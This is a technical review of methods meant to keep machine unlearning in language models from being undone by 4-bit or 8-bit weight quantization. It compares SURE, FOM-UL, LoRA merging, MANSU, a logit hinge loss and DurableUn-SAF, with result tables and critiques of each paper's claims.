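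The paper is inconsistent about whether the ordinary fine-tuned model was tested after 8-bit quantization. The main text describes the comparison models as unquantized, but an appendix says the ordinary fine-tuned model was quantized too. If the appendix is right, the model's rate of 44.2 percent after plain 8-bit quantization means that rounding did little or nothing to restore safety.

NVIDIA trained gpt-oss-20b to avoid needless refusals, but rounding the model back to MXFP4 undid much of that training. This is the closest evidence that plain rounding can reverse a move towards compliance, though the base model was already in MXFP4, which makes erasure much more likely. In the hidden-preference study, which started from an ordinary 16-bit model, rounding weakened or strengthened the unwanted preference depending on the quantizer.

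## How can an update be made to survive quantization?

An update is more likely to survive quantization if training lets all the weights change, makes larger changes to fewer of them, or accounts for rounding. The first approach needs only fp32 master weights or stochastic rounding and has the clearest evidence. Most of the other remedies try to enlarge the updates, on the view that quantization erases them because they are small. At 4 bits, several models trained with these remedies still do not reproduce the text they were trained to forget, but in some cases only because training left them unable to answer much else.

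Choosing the quantizer's scales to preserve the update can also help, but a developer who publishes the weights can't control how other people quantize them. The remedies below therefore change the unlearning itself. A remedy works if the 4-bit model no longer reproduces the forget set but still answers other questions. Testing it also requires a model unlearned the ordinary way whose forgotten knowledge returns under the same quantizer, because otherwise the test can't show that the remedy fixed anything.

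### Larger steps in fewer places

Zhang and colleagues, who reported the problem in a 2024 paper, also proposed a remedy called SURE (saliency-based unlearning with a large learning rate). SURE raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 for both the forget loss and the retain loss. A rate this high can damage the whole model or bias it towards the retain set, so SURE trains only selected modules, which are parts of a layer such as an attention head or a feed-forward block.

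Each module i gets a saliency score

sᵢ = ‖∇L_forget‖

where the gradient covers only that module's weights and comes from the original model. It measures how quickly the forget loss would change as those weights change. SURE trains the modules that score at or above a threshold and freezes the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, which train about 10, 5 and 1 percent of the modules. The score isn't divided by the number of weights, so large modules tend to score higher.

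The table shows 4-bit scores on Books, first with ordinary unlearning and then with SURE.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| GA+GDR | 17.9 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 4.8 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
| GA+KLR | 75.6 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 28.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
| NPO+GDR | 66.0 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
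| NPO+KLR | 70.9 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 50.4 → 34.9 |

SURE worked best with NPO+GDR. Verbatim recall fell from 66.0 to 0.0, and the score on forget-set questions almost matched the retrained model's. However, retained knowledge was ten points lower with SURE. The gap was similar before quantization (57.0 without SURE and 46.1 with it), so most of the loss came from SURE's training rather than from rounding.

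With NPO+KLR, the model stopped reciting Harry Potter but answered questions about the books as well as the quantized original did. SURE also made this method worse at removing facts in full precision, raising the score on forget-set questions from 22.7 to 37.8.

GA+GDR had the opposite problem. With SURE, its full-precision score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 6.7 to 0.0. Its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The 0.2 may be a fraction meaning 20 percent, which is about what guessing would give, since 0.2 percent would be far lower. Either way, the model had lost nearly all the truthfulness and factual recall that these tests measure. The damage did not show up on MMLU because even the original model scored only 28.7 on it, barely above guessing.

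SURE's higher learning rate may have helped by letting more weights change during training, a possibility Zhang and colleagues didn't consider. Their released code stores the weights in bf16, which at the usual rate freezes every weight above 0.0039. If AdamW's largest step is again 1.29 times the learning rate, a rate of 0.00005 raises that cutoff to about 0.031. In the running example the zero cell ends at 0.004, so many weights outside it could now move. Stochastic rounding also lets such weights move, without a higher rate.

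SURE also takes a lot of tuning. The search covered 45 combinations, from three learning rates, five weights for the retain loss and three thresholds. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on these settings.

#### Choosing layers by what they would damage

SURE's score ignores how much a module matters to the knowledge that the model should keep. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, compare the two effects. Their method, FOM-UL, scores each layer ℓ as

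Sig(ℓ) = ‖∇L_forget‖ / (‖∇L_retain‖ + ε)

where both gradients cover only that layer's weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one layer has a forget gradient of 4 and a retain gradient of 8, while another has gradients of 2 and 1. SURE's rule would favour the first layer because its forget gradient is larger. FOM-UL would favour the second, which scores 2 instead of 0.5.

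FOM-UL starts with a few high-scoring layers and adds the next one whenever the model still retains too much of the data to be forgotten. Besides the usual forget and retain losses, it uses a third loss that pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's.

Ranjan and colleagues tested quantized versions of Llama-3.2-1B on factual questions from TOFU. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 58.0 on recall and 29.0 on retained knowledge before unlearning.

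| Method | Recall, full | Recall, 8-bit | Recall, 4-bit | Retained, full | Retained, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO+GDR | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 |

At 4 bits, FOM-UL and SURE have almost the same recall, and FOM-UL keeps slightly more of the other knowledge. FOM-UL had lower recall in full precision, but it lost that advantage because its recall doubled after quantization, a larger increase than SURE's. Two thirds of FOM-UL's increase had already happened at 8 bits, which is hard to explain by erasure alone because 8-bit rounding usually leaves unlearning intact.

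There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. For every method, the scores on News and Books are identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for two such different collections. The paper also lists only 7 million trainable weights for FOM-UL on Llama-2-7B, although a single layer of that model has about 200 million. Training whole layers would therefore take much more memory and time than the listed 8 GB and 20 minutes.

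#### Counting the weights that change cells

Ranjan and colleagues argue that concentrating the update makes rounding less likely to erase it. One way to check is to measure the bin-change fraction, the share of weights whose rounded value changes. This fraction depends on which weights we count. *QUAIL* compares the rounded values of all the model's weights, while Ranjan and colleagues state their condition for erasure in terms of the edited weights.

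The two definitions can give very different results. In the model that *QUAIL* examined, 1.0 percent of all weights changed cells at 8 bits, when each weight matrix had its own scale. But 83 percent of the weights had never moved during training. Of those that had moved, about 5.9 percent changed cells. At 4 bits the two figures were 0.06 and 0.35 percent.

The gap between the two definitions is wider for a method that trains only a few layers. If it edits 3 percent of the weights and a tenth of those change bins, the bin-change fraction is 10 percent of the edited weights but 0.3 percent of all weights. Comparing methods is meaningful only if the same definition is used for both. Even then, a low fraction doesn't mean the update is gone.

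### Unlearning through an adapter

Abitante and colleagues make the update larger by training a LoRA adapter and merging it into the weights before rounding. The merged weights are

W + (α/r) · BA

where r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. The paper's search covered ranks from 16 to 128, scaling factors α/r of 0.5, 1 and 2, and learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0007, which are 10 and 70 times the usual rate for unlearning.

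These rates apply to the entries of A and B, so we can't compare them directly with ordinary learning rates. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products. If the entries of A and B are both about 0.01, each product is about 0.0001, and with r = 16, products with random signs add up to about 0.0004. That is four times the update in the running example, enough to move one weight in twenty across a 4-bit boundary instead of one in eighty. Doubling the scaling factor doubles the merged update for the same A and B. AdamW's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so raising the scaling factor works much like raising the learning rate.

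Abitante and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the 4-bit scores, first for full fine-tuning and then for LoRA.

| Method | Books, verbatim | Books, retained | News, verbatim | News, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| GA+GDR | 0.0 → 0.0 | 53.8 → 53.2 | 42.1 → 40.2 | 40.1 → 44.8 |
| GA+KLR | 0.0 → 0.1 | 44.1 → 50.3 | 43.4 → 41.7 | 44.2 → 47.8 |
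| NPO+GDR | 41.2 → 20.3 | 50.2 → 58.1 | 23.9 → 37.8 | 44.0 → 46.4 |
| NPO+KLR | 38.7 → 17.0 | 48.5 → 42.0 | 22.1 → 28.2 | 44.8 → 40.0 |

LoRA's largest gain in retained knowledge was 7.9 points, for NPO+GDR on Books. It also halved this method's verbatim recall. But the model scored 36.6 on forget-set questions, almost the same as the quantized original's 36.4, so it had not lost the facts. LoRA most clearly improved GA+KLR on Books, where the score on forget-set questions fell from 23.6 to zero and privacy leakage moved from −25.7 to −5.9, much closer to the ideal of zero.

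On News, LoRA made verbatim recall substantially worse for both NPO methods. The two gradient-ascent methods had barely started to unlearn, with or without LoRA, since their recall was close to the original model's. Their retained scores may be higher simply because the models had changed less.

These results provide little evidence about how to make an update survive quantization, because quantization didn't undo the unlearning in the fully fine-tuned models. The scores don't support Abitante and colleagues' conclusion that full fine-tuning fails at 4 bits. In all eight comparisons, the fully fine-tuned model's verbatim recall stayed the same or fell after 4-bit rounding. With NPO+GDR on Books, for example, it fell from 54.6 to 41.2. Retained knowledge also fell, but by about as much as it did when the original model was quantized. LoRA mostly helped by improving the trade-off between forgetting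 and retained knowledge on Books.

The comparison may also have a confound. The paper gives bf16 as the precision of the unquantized models but doesn't state how full fine-tuning stored its weights during training. If it stored them only in bf16, rounding could have kept most of them from changing. LoRA avoids this because each step changes the small matrices A and B, and the software adds their product to the base weights only once, at the end. Full fine-tuning with fp32 master weights would show whether LoRA's low rank matters or whether LoRA only lets more weights change.

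Tuning could also explain some of the difference. Abitante and colleagues describe a search over rank, scaling, learning rate, training length and choice of layers for LoRA, but only over the retain weight for full fine-tuning. Still, LoRA is simple to try and adds no overhead after merging.

### Setting a minimum size for each change

Sadhu and colleagues take the threshold argument furthest. Their method, MANSU, trains a few layers, then enlarges every change they consider too small to survive NF4. Its three stages are circuit selection, projection and the floor.

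The first stage looks for the layers that produce the answers to be forgotten. For each of 50 forget-set questions, the software runs one prompt with the correct answer and another with a wrong answer in the same place. It moves the model's internal activations from one case to the other in five steps and uses gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference in output. It then ranks the feed-forward layers by the sum of the contributions flowing into each. For biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top five layers were 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29. This stage takes about 20 minutes on one large GPU.

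The second stage trains these layers with gradient ascent. To protect the weights that matter most to retained knowledge, it sets the gradient to zero for any weight whose Fisher information on retained answers is too high. Sadhu and colleagues call this a projection because it approximates removing the directions that would raise the retain loss. A second loss keeps the outputs close to the original model's on MMLU questions. MANSU was tested on different MMLU questions, but training on the same benchmark probably helped its score.

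The last stage raises any weight change smaller than 0.00084 in size to 0.00084, in the same direction. According to the paper's settings, training lasted at most 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so no weight should have moved by much more than 0.00003. This minimum would then enlarge practically every change at least twentyfold. The final update would preserve the direction in which training moved each weight, but not how far.

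One passage in the appendix contradicts this and describes setting changes below the floor to zero. With these settings, that would erase the whole update, so the researchers more likely raised those changes instead.

#### Why the floor doesn't guarantee a new value

The floor is too small to guarantee that each changed weight will round to a new value, although Sadhu and colleagues present it as such a guarantee. A change is certain to move a weight into another cell only if it is at least as large as that weight's current cell. NF4's cells vary in width, but the floor is only about 70 percent of the smallest gap between NF4 values.

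With the paper's typical scale of 0.015, the zero cell is about 0.0013 wide and the widest cell about 0.0036. If weights are spread evenly within their cells, a change of 0.00084 has about a 66 percent chance of moving a weight out of the zero cell and a 24 percent chance of moving it out of the widest one. A floor equal to the full gap, 0.0012, would still be slightly less than the width of the zero cell. To guarantee that a weight leaves the widest cell, the floor would have to be about 0.0036.

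The paper partly acknowledges this by limiting its proof to weights in the narrow cells near zero and relying on test results for the rest. The floor is too small even for those narrow cells. But an update can survive on average without this guarantee, even when most weights stay in their cells.

#### Results and ablations

On the biology questions, MANSU lowered Llama's accuracy from 0.763 to 0.430, and NF4 lowered it further to 0.390. Sadhu and colleagues say that quantization amplified the forgetting. Ordinary rounding damage could also explain the second drop, since they don't report how much NF4 lowers the original model's score. That drop is about 12 questions out of 300, so part of it may be chance.

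Ordinary NPO did nearly as well in the same test, with an accuracy of 0.423 after NF4 and an MMLU score of 0.563, against 0.573 on MMLU for MANSU. On Qwen-3-8B, MANSU preserved general knowledge much better than NPO, with an MMLU score of 0.729 instead of 0.492, but it removed much less of the biology knowledge. After NF4, the model unlearned with MANSU answered 58 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 32 percent with NPO and 80 percent before unlearning.

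The ablations below each change one part of the method on Llama.

| Version | Biology, full | Biology, NF4 | MMLU, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.390 | 0.573 |
| No floor | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.471 |
| No projection | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.449 |
| Random layers | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.470 |
| Lowest-ranked layers | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.451 |
| Whole network, with floor | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.443 |

Without the floor, biology accuracy still didn't recover after NF4, and chemistry and cybersecurity accuracy rose by only 0.004 and 0.003. The floor mainly strengthened forgetting in full precision, as we would expect from a much larger update.

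However, MMLU was ten points higher with the floor, which is odd because enlarging every change after training shouldn't repair the model. The paper's procedure also keeps only checkpoints whose MMLU score fell by no more than 0.08, yet the model without the floor had lost 0.13. The ablations apparently didn't follow the described procedure, so the removed part may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

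The choice of layers seems to matter. Updating the lowest-ranked layers gave weaker forgetting and the only clear recovery, though updating the whole network also led to a slight rise. Sadhu and colleagues also reran the attribution after unlearning to measure how much the selected connections had changed. The change was 1.143 for MANSU and 0.743 for random layers. But it was 1.433 for SimNPO, which had wrecked the model, so a high value can also mean general damage.

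#### Why the floor failed on the whole network

When Sadhu and colleagues applied the floor to an update of the whole network, accuracy on biology stayed near 0.70. They suggest that updates with opposite signs cancelled below the floor during NF4 rounding. But NF4 rounds each weight separately once it has set the scale, so one weight's increase can't cancel another's decrease.

The extra noise from the floor is a better explanation. An update that moves n weights by 0.00084 each has a length of 0.00084 · √n. This is about 13 for the 3.2 percent of weights that MANSU changed, and about 75 for all 8 billion. Gradient ascent on the whole model produced an update with a length of only about 0.1, so raising every change to the floor would make the update nearly 700 times longer. Most of those tiny changes probably had little to do with biology, but the floor made them as large as the important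 ones. That would damage the model without removing much of the targeted knowledge.

Quantization caused only a small part of the failure. This version had forgotten very little even in full precision, partly because it used a weaker unlearning method. NF4 raised its accuracy by only 0.013, or four questions.

### Training with the rounding in view

In the gpt-oss experiment, quantization-aware training preserved a learned behaviour by letting the model adapt to its rounded weights. Two 2026 papers incorporate the quantizer into unlearning, but only one rounds the weights during training.

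#### A margin between the outputs

*QUAIL* proposes an extra loss that compares the unlearned model with the original on forget-set text. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If z and z′ are the original and new logits and K is the number of possible tokens, the loss is

(1/K) · Σ max(0, m/2 − |z′ₖ − zₖ|)

with m = 1. It penalizes the model for every logit that differs from the original by less than 0.5 and ignores larger differences. This is called a hinge loss.

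A gap between the logits does not force the weights to cross rounding boundaries, although the paper argues that it does and presents m as a stand-in for the quantization step. A logit depends on billions of weights, so it can change by 0.5 even if each weight moves by far less than a step. Gradient ascent changes logits in this way, often by much more than 0.5. The model could in principle also satisfy the loss by adding 0.5 to every logit, which would leave all of its probabilities unchanged.

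The results don't support the method either. On News, 4-bit verbatim recall was 24.4 with ordinary GA+GDR. With the hinge loss, it ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original model. The best setting lowered recall by only 0.2 points, and retained knowledge fell from 49.0 to 45.6.

*QUAIL* highlights another setting because its privacy leakage was close to zero in full precision. After 4-bit rounding, however, privacy leakage was −99.8, the same as for the quantized original model, and verbatim recall had risen from 26.1 to 35.0. On a second dataset, of tweets labelled as true or false, quantization changed the scores little whether or not training used the hinge loss. Unlearning hadn't lowered the score on the tweets even before quantization, so they couldn't be used to test whether the hinge loss helps unlearning survive it.

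#### Forgetting in full precision and at 4 bits

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, include the rounding directly. Their method, DurableUn-SAF, minimizes

−L_forget(θ) − α · L_forget(Q(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and Q rounds them to INT4. The first term is ordinary gradient ascent, and the second applies the same pressure to the rounded model. As in other quantization-aware training, the software ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. The second term is off for the first 100 of 300 steps and then increases until step 200.

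The experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its base in NF4 and a LoRA adapter in 16 bits. Khan and Sohel say their main test simulates INT4 rounding of the adapter's weights without merging them into the base. This is unusual, since most software leaves adapters in 16 bits. The description may also be incomplete. INT4 forget accuracy was 16.9 percent when training rounded only the adapter and 4.4 percent when it rounded all the linear layers. If the test rounded only the adapter, it is hard to see why training needed to round the base as well.

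In a more realistic test, they merged the adapter, saved the model in bf16 and loaded it with bitsandbytes in 8 bits or NF4. The table gives percent accuracy on the forget set. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, and SalUn trains only the weights that most affect the forget loss.

| Method | Unmerged, before → INT4 | Merged, bf16 | Merged, 8-bit | Merged, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8 → 26.2 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
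| GradDiff | 0.8 → 15.1 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| SalUn | 1.1 → 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 4.0 → 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The knowledge returned in the INT4 simulation but not in the merged NF4 models. The abstract describes recovery of "up to 22" without giving a unit. The largest increase was 23 points for Llama, from gradient ascent on TOFU, and 30 points for Mistral-7B. On two other datasets, historical figures and MUSE news articles, INT4 slightly lowered the forget accuracy of gradient ascent. The paper's claim that recovery gets worse on harder datasets therefore doesn't hold.

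Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because forget accuracy was zero for every method in their 8-bit simulation. But the simulation used one scale for all the weights, which may have broken the models. Even methods that had failed to unlearn scored zero, including NPO, which had scored 63.6 percent before rounding. The merged 8-bit models, which used real quantization software, did not score zero.

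#### The claimed three-way trade-off

DurableUn-SAF kept forget accuracy below 5 percent at every precision, but it also destroyed the knowledge it was meant to retain. The table shows the results, in percent, as α increased.

| α | Forget, full | Retain, full | Forget, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

At an α of 1.5 or more, the model answered almost nothing correctly from either set. Khan and Sohel call this proof that durable forgetting is possible, not a usable system, but any sufficiently broken model would pass the same test. The rounding term makes this outcome likely because it rewards wrong answers without limit, as gradient ascent does in general. Quantization-aware training worked better on gpt-oss, where the model had correct examples to learn from.

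The paper proposes a "trilemma" in which no method can keep forget accuracy at or below 5 percent in full precision, keep it there in INT4, and still retain at least 50 percent accuracy on the rest. However, one of its own runs does all three. SalUn, with its published learning rate of 0.0001 and 500 steps, scored 1.3 percent on the forget set, 4.4 percent on the same set after INT4 rounding, and 56.4 percent on the retain set. With two other random seeds, it missed the INT4 limit by about half a point but met the other two conditions. There may well be a trade-off, but these results don't show a hard boundary.

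The theoretical argument also has a gap. If a small update greatly raises the forget loss, the loss must be steep near the unlearned model, so rounding error in the worst direction could undo the forgetting. Khan and Sohel treat this worst-case recovery as a minimum, but real rounding errors may point in other directions.

SalUn's near success resembles SURE's, as both methods apply a higher learning rate to the weights or modules that matter most to the forget set. SalUn took 35 minutes of GPU time, slightly less than DurableUn-SAF's 37 minutes, while plain gradient ascent took 8 minutes.

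### Evidence and cost

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence at 4 bits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 master weights or stochastic rounding | How training stores the weights | Largely prevents recovery in direct comparisons; weaker with very coarse quantizers | Extra memory for fp32 copies; the learning rate may need lowering |
| SURE | Higher learning rate in the modules with the largest forget gradients | Cuts recall sharply on Books; facts remain with NPO+KLR | Retained score drops by 6 to 16 points; 45 settings to search |
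| FOM-UL | Trains layers with a high ratio of forget to retain gradient | Same recall as SURE on a 1-billion-weight model; some results look unreliable | Retained score falls from 29 to 20 after rounding |
| LoRA, merged before rounding | Learning rate, scaling and rank of the update | Better trade-off on Books, mixed on News; ordinary models showed no recovery | Wide search over settings; no added cost after merging |
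| MANSU | Selects layers and enlarges small changes | No recovery, but none without the floor on biology either | Attribution run; floor tuned to NF4; weak forgetting on Qwen |
| Hinge loss on logits | Distance between old and new outputs | Recall improves by 0.2 points at best | Must store the original model's logits |
| DurableUn-SAF | Adds forgetting pressure on rounded weights | Forget accuracy stays below 5 percent | Retained accuracy falls from 52 to 4.5 percent |
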